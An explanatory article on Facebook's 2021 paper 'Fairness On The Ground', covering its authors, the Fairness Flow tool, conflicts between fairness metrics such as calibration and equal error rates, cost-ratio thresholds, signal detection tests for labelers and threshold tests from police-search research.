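# Facebook's "Fairness On The Ground" paper on algorithmic fairness in production systems

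## The paper and the fairness definitions it responds to

Algorithmic fairness research studies how automated decisions affect different groups of people, such as men and women or speakers of different languages. Most of these decisions rely on machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from past examples to predict, for instance, whether a borrower will repay, a defendant will be arrested again, or a post breaks a platform's rules. Computer scientists have borrowed from law and moral philosophy to try to write formulas for what it means for a model to treat groups fairly. There are dozens of these formulas, and many contradict each other.

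*Fairness On The Ground*, by Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), is a twelve-page paper on what to do with the fairness formulas inside a large company, in this case Facebook (now Meta), where a model is already running and somebody has to decide whether it is fair enough. The authors posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 10 March 2021 with fourteen names on it, and a revision on 24 March listed sixteen. Facebook (2021) announced the work on its AI blog on 11 March and called fairness a process, "not simply a property of a system". The authors report no measurements from any Facebook system, and all their numbers describe hypothetical patients and posts that illustrate a method.

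Much of the paper's content reflects its authors' backgrounds. Sam Corbett-Davies, a research science manager, had co-written *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), and the main mathematical idea in both papers is the threshold at which a system should act. He wrote the blog announcement with Miranda Bogen, who came from policy. Before joining Facebook, she had researched technology and civil rights at Upturn, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, according to IAPP's profile *Miranda Bogen*.

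Two visiting scientists brought expertise in philosophy and political theory. Kate Vredenburgh is a philosopher at the London School of Economics whose interests include egalitarianism and fair allocation, according to LSE's page *Dr Kate Vredenburgh*. She spent time with the Responsible AI team, according to Principia's *Kate Vredenburgh*. Joshua Simons was a doctoral candidate in government at Harvard. His dissertation was about why the use of statistics in decisions is political, according to CRASSH, a research center in Cambridge. Chloé Bakalar, first on the alphabetical list, taught moral and political philosophy at Temple University. She joined the team in May 2019 and built its applied ethics program, according to Health Evolution's *Discussion Leader*. She was the company's chief ethicist until 2025 and then moved to OpenAI, as The Swarthmore Phoenix reported in *AI and the Future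 of Humanity* (2026).

### The team and its measuring tool

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, another of the sixteen, founded the team. He had joined Facebook in 2012 to work on advertising and later ran Applied Machine Learning, the group that put models into the company's products. In March 2018, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's chief technology officer then asked Quiñonero Candela to examine how the company's algorithms affected society, as Hao (2021) recounts in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, and in April he started the Society and AI Lab with five people. One of them, the research scientist Isabel Kloumann, brought an early tool for measuring bias in models.

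Within weeks, on 2 May 2018, Facebook presented the tool publicly as Fairness Flow. Facebook first tested it on the algorithm that matches job seekers with employers, according to Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias*. Kloumann and her colleagues compared the quality of the recommendations for men and women, and for people over and under 40. Facebook did not say whether they had found any bias. It named the Brookings Institution among the outside bodies that had helped develop the tool, but a Brookings spokesperson said the institution had invited Facebook to roundtables for a Brookings paper and had not worked on the tool.

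In September 2018 Mark Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since the lab's founding, and bias became the lab's top priority. Hao attributes that choice to Republican accusations of anti-conservative bias and to the prospect of regulation. Facebook disputes this account. In 2020 the lab merged with a data privacy team to form Responsible AI, which produced the paper.

By then Fairness Flow had grown into a software library that product teams could use on models already in service. Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021) describes the procedure. To test a model, an engineer supplies its predictions, the group each case belongs to (by gender or age, for example) and the labels, or recorded answers. Many labels come from labelers, people the company pays to judge whether a post breaks a written policy. The engineer gets a report on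 each group with the number of examples, the model's accuracy and any tendency to over- or underpredict. To test the labelers, the engineer compares their verdicts with those of experts and uses signal detection theory, a model from psychology, to distinguish difficulty in judging posts from differences in the standards applied to each group.

Facebook described the tool as purely diagnostic. Its use was optional, and it did not work on every type of model. Hao reports that the documentation offered engineers four definitions of fairness to choose from, depending on their purpose.

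### Why the definitions conflict

People have to choose between fairness definitions for mathematical reasons as well as reasons of taste, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a platform runs a model that looks for harassment. The model gives every post a risk score of either 10% or 60% and removes the posts that score 60%. Experts then check 100 posts from each of two groups of users for the platform.

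| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harassing posts, out of 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Scored 60% and removed | 60 (36 harassing, 24 harmless) | 20 (12 harassing, 8 harmless) |
| Scored 10% and left up | 40 (4 harassing, 36 harmless) | 80 (8 harassing, 72 harmless) |
| False positive rate | 24 of 60 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 4 of 40 = 10% | 8 of 20 = 40% |

A false positive is a mistaken action, here the removal of a harmless post. A false negative is a mistaken failure to act, here leaving a harassing post up. A group's false positive rate is the share of its harmless posts that are removed, and its false negative rate is the share of its harassing posts that stay up. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all the group's posts that are actually harassing, which is 40% in group A and 20% in group B.

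Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires that each group receive the positive decision at the same rate. Here the positive decision is removal, and the model fails because the rates are 60% and 20%. Passing seems undesirable in this case, because Group B has only 20 harassing posts, so a platform that removed 60 posts from each group would have to take down at least 40 harmless ones from B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the metric well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but difficult to motivate for predicting who will reoffend.

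Equal error rates requires the false positive rate, the false negative rate, or both to be the same for each group. The model fails every version of this definition because it removes harmless posts from group A four times as often as those from group B, and misses harassment from group B four times as often as harassment from group A.

Calibration means that, for example, 30% of the cases given a risk score of 30% turn out positive. The model here is calibrated for both groups. Of the posts scored 60%, 60% are harassing in each group (36 of 60 in group A and 12 of 20 in group B), and the rate for posts scored 10% also matches the score. In an interview, Weights & Biases' *Joaquin Candela — Definitions of Fairness*, Quiñonero Candela described how Facebook used calibration during an election in India. Models found posts on civic matters so that human reviewers could look at those first, and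 his team wanted a score of 0.6 to mean roughly 60% in every language. If a model had overpredicted for one language, reviewers would have spent too much time on posts in that language and too little on posts in another.

So one and the same model is fair by calibration and unfair by equal error rates. Better engineering would not rescue it, short of perfect prediction. Chouldechova gives the reason in an equation that follows from counting the cells of such a table:

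$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, *p* is the base rate, and PPV is the share of removed posts that were actually harassing. PPV is 60% in both groups, so the middle factor is 2/3 for each. The first factor is 2/3 for group A and 1/4 for group B because their base rates differ. FPR must therefore be 4/9 of (1 − FNR) in group A and 1/6 of (1 − FNR) in group B. The two groups can't have the same FPR and the same FNR unless the model removes nothing.

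If the platform adjusted the model to give group B the same error rates as group A, it would remove 18 of B's 20 harassing posts and 32 of its 80 harmless ones. Only 36% of B's removed posts would then be harassing, compared with 60% of A's, so the flag would no longer be equally reliable for both groups.

A similar dispute, with far higher stakes and wide publicity, had arisen over COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not. The maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. In the data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the recidivism rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. Chouldechova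 showed that, because these rates differed, a tool with the property Northpointe described had to produce some gap of the kind ProPublica found.

Equal PPV is not quite the same as calibration, because a calibrated model that uses more than two scores can still have a different PPV in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) gave the general result for calibration in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. (Manish Raghavan later became one of the sixteen Facebook authors.) Instead of comparing error rates, they compared average scores, which should be equal across groups within harmless cases and within harmful cases. The invented table doesn't meet this condition, since harmless posts average 30% in group A and 15% in group B, and harassing posts average 55% and 40%.

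The theorem is that calibration and both of these balance conditions can hold together in only two situations, perfect prediction and equal base rates. The core of it takes a few lines. Let *x* be the average score of the harassing posts and *y* that of the harmless ones. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of harassing posts, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, or

$$y = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-x)$$

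If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups whose base rates differ, this can hold for both groups only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means the model is never wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved a version for conditions that hold only approximately, so a platform cannot avoid the problem by accepting near equality on every condition. The result applies to human decision-makers as much as to software.

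### What the authors found missing

Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend a way of settling such conflicts. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Bakalar and colleagues start from a similar view, and their first complaint about the research is that its metrics leave the ethical questions unanswered. The table above does not settle what should count as harassment, whether an insult is worse when its target belongs to a vulnerable group, or how many harmless posts a platform may fairly sacrifice to catch one threat. An engineer who picks a metric has taken a position on some of these questions, perhaps without noticing. The complaint is a little unfair to the theorists, who had made the same point themselves, but it is a stronger objection to the habit of treating a metric as a test that a product passes or fails.

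They also complain that some metrics can hurt the people they are meant to protect. If a hospital can equalize a metric between two groups only by diagnosing one group less well, patients in that group are worse off and perhaps nobody is better off. The authors are troubled that some health care papers still recommend lower diagnostic performance in the name of fairness. Their fuller argument depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

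The remaining complaint is that most methods assume the recorded labels are true. The 40 harassing posts in group A count as harassing because an expert said so, and in practice that decision would more often fall to a labeler working through a queue. If labelers misread group A's slang as abuse, a model trained on their labels will learn the mistake, and it won't show up in any rate that an engineer computes against those labels. This matters a great deal for harassment but hardly at all for click prediction, since a website can record exactly who clicked.

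The authors wrote in 2021 that few of the proposed methods had been used in real systems. Their short survey of what companies had tried is now dated. Some companies had collected better training data, for instance with more varied faces for image recognition. Others had adopted documentation in the form of "datasheets", which record where a dataset came from, and "model cards", which describe what a model is for and how well it works on different groups. Instagram had begun to use model cards. LinkedIn had gone further and changed its search tool for recruiters so that the results were balanced by gender.

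In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019), Alex Beutel and colleagues at Google gave one of the few detailed accounts of applying a fairness metric to a live product. They tried to improve a production model's equality of opportunity, a metric from the equal-error-rates family. They could not set a separate threshold for each group because they could not reliably observe group membership when the model made a decision. Adversarial training, the usual alternative, was sometimes unstable, so they added a training penalty on the correlation between the model's output and group membership. The penalty narrowed the gap between groups, and they found that using a larger model could narrow it too. Bakalar and colleagues are wary of such penalties because a gap may come from missing data or a badly chosen target, which a change to the training formula does not fix.

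"Fairness On The Ground" proposes that people who know the product, and have consulted those it affects, openly choose how to trade one kind of error against another. Statistics are then used to check whether the models and the labelers achieve that trade-off in practice.

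## Why the paper rejects equal error rates as the default

Choosing a trade-off openly means saying how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Bakalar and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical doctor deciding which patients should get chemotherapy. A false positive is needless chemotherapy, and a false negative is an untreated cancer that may kill the patient. After consulting experts and other stakeholders, the doctor judges that a missed cancer is 4 times worse than needless chemotherapy, so the cost ratio, *c*, is 4.

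The doctor doesn't know who has cancer but can sort patients into four risk categories. There are 34 women, 9 of whom have cancer, and 32 men, 7 of whom do. Each needless treatment counts as 1 unit of harm and each missed cancer as 4.

| Risk of cancer | Women with cancer | Cost of treating them all | Cost of treating none | Men with cancer | Cost of treating them all | Cost of treating none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
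| 10% | 1 of 10 | 9 | 4 | 1 of 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 in 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 of 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 25% | 2 of 8 | 6 | 8 | 1 of 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 of 10 | 5 | 20 | 3 of 6 | 3 | 12 |

For both sexes, treatment is the cheaper choice in the two riskiest categories and the dearer one in the other two. The general rule comes from considering a single patient whose risk is *p*. Treatment has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, the chance that it is needless, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *cp*. The doctor should therefore treat when

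$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

which is 20% when *c* is 4. No patient here has a risk between 1 in 6 and 25%, so any threshold in that range leads to the same decisions.

Bakalar and colleagues derive the rule with calculus for a continuous risk score. Suppose the doctor raises the decision threshold *t* very slightly, so that patients who score exactly *t* no longer get treatment. Let *f*(*t*) be the density of patients at that score and *p*(*t*) their actual probability of having cancer. False positives fall by *f*(*t*)(1 − *p*(*t*)) and false negatives rise by *f*(*t*)*p*(*t*). The total cost is lowest where the saving and the loss balance:

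$$f(t)\,(1-p(t)) = c\,f(t)\,p(t)$$

The density cancels out and leaves *p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *c*). The paper calls *p*(*t*) the implied threshold. The derivation assumes that risk rises with the score. The number of patients at each level of risk affects how many errors the doctor makes but not the right threshold, and the base rate doesn't appear in the equation. The right threshold is 20% for both women and men, even though this cancer affects 26% of the women and 22% of the men.

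The resulting decisions fail the usual fairness metrics. The doctor misses 2 of the 9 cancers in women, a false negative rate of 22%, and 3 of the 7 in men, a rate of 43%. To equalize the rates, the hospital could treat a random 72% or so of the men in the 1-in-6 category, which would lower the men's rate to 22%. On average, this would catch 1.4 more cancers but give 7.2 more healthy men chemotherapy, so the total harm to men would rise from 18 to about 19.4, without benefiting women. Alternatively, the hospital could raise the women's rate to 43% by no longer treating most of the women in the 25% category. This would increase the total harm to women from 19 to about 20.9, without benefiting men.

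*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) makes the same case with real health data. The researchers used a survey of about 15,000 American adults to estimate each person's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%). If doctors screened everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would screen 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of white Americans without it. They could screen the same share of each group overall by using a threshold of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. But some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then miss a test, and some white Americans would have one they didn't need.

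A good policy normally produces these gaps. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, no cost-minimizing policy gives groups equal false positive rates or equal rates of treatment. Equality would require a coincidence in the shapes of the distributions. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) had already shown in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* that the cost-minimizing policy for equalizing false positive rates gives each group its own threshold.

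### When thresholds should differ

Bakalar and colleagues don't think equal thresholds are always right. If the cancer were more aggressive in women, a missed case would do more harm and the women's threshold should fall. If the ratio for women were 6, their threshold would be about 14%, and the doctor would also treat the women in the 1-in-6 category. Their false negative rate would drop to 11% while the men's stayed at 43%, so the better policy would have the wider gap in false negative rates.

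In the chemotherapy example, both errors hurt the same patient, so nobody gains from a worse threshold. Spam filtering is harder because a publisher loses when the filter hides a legitimate post, while a reader loses when spam gets through. Publishers would want a filter that caught almost nothing, and readers would want a much stricter one, so the platform has to decide whose losses matter more. If it decides that hiding a legitimate post is ten times as bad as showing spam, *c* is 0.1 and the threshold is 1/1.1, or 0.91. "Fairness On The Ground" accepts that such a ratio reflects a platform's priorities and needn't measure harm objectively.

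The platform could also set a ratio for each pairing of publishers and readers, such as posts by men that women see. If it thinks an error is equally bad whoever it affects, it should use the same implied threshold for everyone. If it wanted to give female publishers extra protection, it would treat wrongly hiding a woman's post as a worse error and raise the threshold for women's posts. A court system might likewise require stronger evidence before detaining people from groups that are later penalized more harshly for having been in jail.

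### Inferring a cost ratio from past decisions

Many systems never had an explicit cost ratio. An auditor can run the rule backwards to find one that would justify the decisions:

$$c = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Here *p* is the actual risk at the threshold. Bakalar and colleagues imagine a doctor who treats women in the two riskiest categories and men in the three riskiest. The lowest-risk category treated has a risk of 25% for women and 1 in 6 for men, which gives ratios of 3 and 5. On this reading, the doctor regards a missed cancer as worse in a man. That is fine if the doctor believes it, but the doctor may instead have made a mistake, such as overestimating men's risk.

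The inferred difference depends on an edge case. Treating women at 25% but not at 1 in 6 fits any ratio from 3 to 5, and treating men at 1 in 6 but not at 10% fits any ratio from 5 to 9. At a ratio of 5, where the ranges meet, treating a patient with a 1-in-6 risk is exactly as good as not treating them. A doctor with that single ratio could therefore have made every one of these decisions, though it would be odd to settle all the ties by treating men and not treating women. Scores with many more values would narrow the ranges. Even then, the calculation assumes that the decisions minimize some loss, and it would also produce a ratio for a doctor acting from habit.

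### Harassment and error rates

Bakalar and colleagues add three arguments from content moderation. The first is that equal error rates usually require leniency toward the group that harasses more. In the invented example of groups A and B, the model missed a larger share of group B's harassment, although group B harasses less. To bring B's false negative rate down to A's, the platform would have to remove three quarters of B's posts with a risk score of 10%. It would take down 54 harmless posts to catch 6 harassing ones, while leaving up all of group A's posts with the same score. Normally, only a belief that harassment from group A matters less would justify that.

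"Fairness On The Ground" says "usually" because some score distributions with several peaks reverse the effect, although it notes that none had come up in practice. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) gives conditions that rule out such exceptions. A given score must mean the same risk in both groups, risk must rise with the score, and the group with the higher base rate must become steadily more overrepresented as scores rise. Any single threshold that selects some people and not others then gives that group a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.

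Camp also shows that the gaps have a minimum size. The COMPAS scores meet the condition, so given the difference in recidivism rates in Broward County, either the white false negative rate is at least 1.3 times the Black one, or the Black false positive rate is at least 1.2 times the white one. Camp warns that this does not excuse anyone from checking models for harm.

A platform that also wanted equal removal rates would do even worse. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower bound on the errors of any yes-or-no decision with equal error rates. For two groups of equal size with base rates of 40% and 20%, requiring both equal error rates and equal removal rates makes at least 30% of decisions wrong, the same share as if the platform removed nothing.

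"Fairness On The Ground" next argues that harmless posts dilute the false positive rate. Nobody would remove a post that says "Happy birthday!", but it still counts in the denominator. If group B wrote 80 more birthday greetings, its false positive rate would fall from 10% to 5%, even though the platform had treated every borderline post as before.

Bad actors could exploit the false negative rate in a similar way. Suppose members of group A posted 40 extra insults so blatant that the model caught them all. The group's false negative rate would fall from 10% (4 in 40) to 5% (4 in 80), and a platform committed to keeping it at 10% would have to leave up 4 more harassing posts. An auditor might exclude the obvious cases, but would have to define "obvious", and the more cases the auditor excluded, the closer the test would come to measuring what happens at the threshold.

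### The assumptions behind a single threshold

The case for a single threshold depends on four assumptions: that people can compare the harms of the two kinds of error, that each kind does the same harm in every group, that the scores are equally informative about every group, and that fairness means minimizing harm rather than distributing it equally.

Comparing harms is difficult even in the medical example. Bakalar and colleagues concede that the ratio would differ between patients, but they use the same one for everyone for simplicity. It is harder to compare the harm to a user whose harmless post is removed with the harm to one who reads a threat, and someone could reasonably deny that a single number covers both. The best reply is that any threshold commits the platform to a number. If it removes posts once their estimated risk of being harmful reaches 80%, it is acting as if a wrongful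 removal were four times as bad as missing a harmful post. That is a good reason to examine the number, but it doesn't prove that the number measures harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that people who disagree about the right ratio can still agree to reject a policy that does worse in every respect.

It is easier to assume that costs are equal across groups than to establish it. In their 2017 paper on pretrial detention, Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledged treating all violent crimes as equally costly and detention as equally costly for every defendant. They also left out long-term effects. In the first version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) accepted that such effects can justify different standards. For example, lending rules that differ by group might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and a diverse student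 body may benefit every student. Bakalar and colleagues can answer that their method allows a different ratio for each group whenever there is a reason for one.

That answer doesn't cover harms that compound. The formula assumes that the hundredth wrongful removal from a group does as much damage as the first. If repeated removals drove a small community off the platform, the harm would grow faster than the number of removals. The group's base rate and spread of risk would then matter.

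Unequal information is a more serious problem, because a score can be calibrated even when it leaves out facts that would have helped a group. Suppose the model couldn't process group B's language and gave all 100 of the group's posts a score of 20%. The scores would be calibrated, since 20 of those posts are harassing. With a threshold of 50% for everyone, the platform would leave up all 20. The false negative rate would be 100%, which would lead an auditor who looked at it to investigate, but an auditor who checked only for equal thresholds would find nothing wrong.

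Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how a lender could deliberately discriminate using calibrated scores. In their example, a bank wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, who live mostly in ZIP codes with high default rates. If Black and white residents of the same ZIP code default equally often, the bank can base its scores on ZIP code alone. The scores are calibrated, but the bank rejects nearly all Black applicants, including many whose income and credit history would have qualified them for a loan. Carelessness can also cause harm while scores stay calibrated. When the researchers simulated poor measurements of age and body mass index for Asian patients, the diabetes scores remained calibrated but clustered around the average. The share of Asian patients above the 1.5% screening threshold rose from 81% to 97%, which meant more unnecessary tests.

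The reply is that a different threshold would be the wrong fix. Group B needs a model that can read its language, and the men in the cancer example would gain more from a better test than from random chemotherapy. This fits Bakalar and colleagues' advice to look for the cause of a gap in error rates. Still, the objection shows that equal thresholds are not enough. Equal error rates are a poor target, but a large gap can be a useful sign that the scores are worse for one group.

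The last assumption is about what fairness is for. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's goal, such as profit, rather than the interests of disadvantaged people. In one of Kasy's hypothetical cases, a company's algorithm passes over a Black employee for promotion because it predicts that she is more likely than her colleagues to have children, which might make her less available outside regular hours. If the algorithm maximizes profit, an economist can testify that it isn't discriminatory. Kasy would instead judge the decision by how it affects people's welfare, giving more weight to those who are worse off.

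Bakalar and colleagues are less open to this criticism than the company, because the harms they count include those to patients and users. But simply adding up harms ignores who was already badly off. Sometimes that makes no difference. If the doctor gave double weight to every harm to women, both sides of the comparison would double and the threshold would stay at 20%. Extra weight matters when the two kinds of error harm different people, as with spam, or when treatment is scarce and helping one patient means turning away another.

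Equal error rates are an unreliable way of giving that extra weight. Corbett-Davies and colleagues examined a program of extra care for patients with complex needs, using synthetic data that closely mirror a real hospital's records. The program had room for about 1,000 of roughly 50,000 patients. Enrolling those most likely to have high medical costs brought in 205 Black patients and 758 patients who did turn out to be expensive. Equalizing false negative rates cut those numbers to 113 and 747. Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so equality meant raising the bar for them. Among women aged 25 to 34, where Black patients had lower costs, equality increased Black enrollment. (Cost was a bad target in any case, since Black patients tended to be sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs.)

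Detention is the hardest case for Bakalar and colleagues. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) links equal false positive rates to due process, because a false positive here means jailing someone who would not have offended. If harmless defendants from one group are twice as likely to be jailed, hearing that the policy minimizes total harm may not satisfy them.

Equal false positive rates might not help Black defendants either. Camp describes a hypothetical county where the police arrest many more Black residents for minor offenses. These low-risk defendants would enlarge the denominator of the Black false positive rate and bring it down to the white rate, even though the police had become more discriminatory and no one already in jail had gone free. This is a strong objection to the metric, but it doesn't show that minimizing harm should always come before sharing it equally.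 Bakalar and colleagues see many reasons to reject the opposite view in practice, and their examples support this better for medicine and moderation than for jail.

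## Measuring the standard that models and labelers apply

Once a platform has chosen a cost ratio, it must check whether its models and labelers apply it. Bakalar and colleagues explain how to do this, using the example of a system that removes bullying and harassment. The platform removes posts based on labelers' verdicts and also trains a model on those verdicts. The model sends suspicious posts to labelers and removes the most blatant ones automatically. If the cost ratio is the same for every group, the model and the labelers should apply the same implied threshold to each group.

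### Models

The decision threshold is easy to find because engineers set it. If it is 0.8, the implied threshold is the share of posts scoring exactly 0.8 that are bullying, which equals 80% only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose 80% of group A's posts at that score are bullying but only 60% of group B's are. The platform is then removing B's posts on weaker evidence, even though it uses one decision threshold for everyone. Some models produce scores that don't fall between 0 and 1, so their decision thresholds can't be read as probabilities.

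Hardly any post scores exactly 0.8, so an engineer might average the outcomes of posts in a window around 0.8. This average will usually be too low because bullying is rare, which makes low scores more common than high ones, and most posts in the window are near its lower end. Suppose a calibrated model gives 600 of group A's posts a score of 0.7, 300 a score of 0.8 and 100 a score of 0.9. Of these 1,000 posts, 750 are bullying, so the average is 75% instead of the correct 80%. The average can also create a false gap between groups. If group B had 400, 300 and 300 posts at the same scores, its average would be 79%, although the model is calibrated for both groups.

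To avoid this, Bakalar and colleagues fit a straight line to the posts near the threshold:

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1(s_i - t) + \varepsilon_i$$

*Y* is 1 if a post is bullying and 0 if it isn't, *s* is its score, *t* is the decision threshold and *ε* is the error left over. For a post that scores exactly *t*, the middle term disappears, so the intercept *β*₀ estimates the share of bullying at the threshold. The authors call this estimate the "prevalence at the threshold". Posts closer to the threshold count for more, according to the weight

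$$w_i = \left[1-\left(\frac{|s_i-t|}{d}\right)^3\right]^3$$

where *d* is the distance from the threshold to the edge of the window. A post at the threshold has a weight of 1, one halfway to the edge has a weight of 0.67, and one at the edge has none. In the invented example the line would run through 70%, 80% and 90%, giving an intercept of 80% for both groups.

"Fairness On The Ground" treats a statistically significant difference between groups as a sign that the system favors one of them. Whether a difference is significant depends heavily on the amount of data. With 100 posts from each group right at the threshold, a gap of 10 percentage points could be chance, while with 100,000 from each, a gap of half a point would be significant. A platform therefore also has to decide how large a gap matters.

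### Labelers

A labeler answers yes or no, without giving a score or revealing a threshold. Comparing those answers with an expert's gives error rates, but easy posts distort those rates, as the birthday greetings did for models. Bakalar and colleagues therefore rely on signal detection theory, the psychological model behind Fairness Flow's labeler tests. Researchers have used it since the 1940s and 1950s to study radar operators, doctors and child welfare workers.

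The theory assumes that a labeler reading a post builds up an overall impression of how bad it is, called the signal, and reports the post if the signal exceeds a certain level, called the criterion. Signals from harmless posts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Signals from harassing posts follow a bell curve of the same width, with its mean at *d′*, the separation. The further apart the curves, the easier it is to tell the posts apart. If *k* is the criterion, the false positive rate is the part of the harmless curve above *k*, and the false negative rate is the part of the harassing curve below it:

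$$\text{FPR} = 1-\Phi(k), \qquad \text{FNR} = \Phi(k-d')$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Solving for the two unknowns gives

$$k = \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}), \qquad d' = k-\Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR})$$

Suppose labelers wrongly remove 5% of group B's harmless posts and miss 20% of its harassing ones. The criterion is then 1.64, the point that cuts off the top 5% of the harmless curve, and the separation is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.49. These labelers are fairly skilled, since a random harassing post would give them a stronger signal than a random harmless one 96% of the time.

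The implied threshold is the chance that a post right at the criterion is harassing. At that point the harassing curve is 2.7 times as high as the harmless one. If 10% of group B's posts are harassing, there are nine harmless posts for every harassing one, so the odds are 2.7 to 9, a probability of about 23%. The cost ratio is the same odds turned over, 9 divided by 2.7, or about 3.3. In general, with *p* as the base rate,

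$$c = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\exp\!\left(-k d' + \frac{d'^2}{2}\right)$$

and the implied threshold is again 1/(1 + *c*).

Suppose the labelers have the same error rates on group A, where 20% of posts are harassing. The criterion and separation don't change, but there are only four harmless posts for every harassing one, so the implied threshold rises to about 40% and the cost ratio falls to 1.5. By this measure the labelers are more lenient toward group A, even though the error rates are equal. To hold A to the 23% standard with the same skill, they would have to lower their criterion to 1.32, giving a false positive rate of about 9% and a false negative rate of about 12%.

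It is debatable whether this leniency is unfair. A labeler who demanded the same evidence for every post, regardless of the author's group, could produce exactly these numbers. To pass the test, that labeler would have to remove group A's posts on weaker evidence because other people in the group harass more often. Many people would call that profiling, especially when the labeler's job is only to decide whether a post breaks a written rule. The theory scales the signal separately for each group, so equal criteria don't prove that the labeler demanded equal evidence, but the yes-or-no answers can't rule out that possibility.

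The method also assumes that the expert is right, which outside researchers have criticized. If experts share the labelers' misreadings, the comparison will not detect them.

Two bell curves also poorly describe posts that fall into three kinds: plainly harassing, plainly harmless and ambiguous. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates will be wrong when the curves don't fit the posts. In the example, if group B added 900 birthday greetings to every 1,000 posts and labelers left them all up, the false positive rate would halve to 2.5% and the estimated implied threshold would fall from 23% to 21%. With 17,100 greetings, the false positive rate would fall to 0.25% and the estimated threshold to 17%. The threshold estimate is much steadier than the false positive rate, but it still changes when the labelers' standard hasn't. A more flexible version of the model lets its parameters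 vary with the circumstances of each decision, but Bakalar and colleagues chose the simpler one because it was easier to use on many labeling tasks.

The method also cannot distinguish a hard task from careless work. Suppose labelers rushed through group B's posts and their separation fell to 1. They could miss 69% of the harassment and wrongly remove 7% of the harmless posts, and their implied threshold would still be 23%. The low separation would appear in the results, but difficult posts could equally have caused it. Bakalar and colleagues suggest addressing this with the drift-diffusion model, which extends signal detection theory to take into account how long people spend on each decision.

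### Tests developed for police searches

Researchers who study the police face a similar problem with less data, because nobody learns what was in the cars that officers didn't search. They have traditionally compared either how often officers search each group (the benchmark test) or how often those searches find something (the outcome test). Both tests can mislead. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine white drivers who have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers who have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search every driver with more than a 10% chance will find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the Black drivers. The outcome test would suggest bias against Black drivers, although the officers applied the same standard to both groups.

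Their alternative, the threshold test, estimates the standard itself. Each combination of race and police department has three unknowns (the threshold, the average risk and the spread of risk) but only two observed numbers, the search rate and the success rate. To make the estimate possible, the researchers assume that risk follows a particular family of curves, whose parameters combine an effect of race with an effect of department. They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local departments between 2009 and 2014.

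| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Inferred threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

In Raleigh, officers found contraband on 16% of the Black drivers they searched and 13% of the white drivers, so the outcome test pointed to bias against white drivers. The threshold test pointed to bias against Black drivers, with a search threshold of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues also simulated officers whose standards varied from stop to stop, and the statewide gap persisted.

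Goel later became more critical of the threshold test. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) object that the data alone don't determine the test's results, which are sensitive to the assumed curves. Their test requires the two traditional tests to agree. If officers search members of a group more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches, they are holding that group to a lower standard of evidence.

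Suppose officers held the group to the same standard as others or a higher one. If its members carried contraband less often than others, officers would search them no more often. If they carried it more often, searches of them would succeed at least as often. So the group couldn't have both a higher search rate and a lower success rate. The proof requires the condition Camp used for error rates, that one group becomes steadily more overrepresented as risk rises. Gaebler and Goel found that this roughly held in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and policing. In 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies in 2022, their test indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32.

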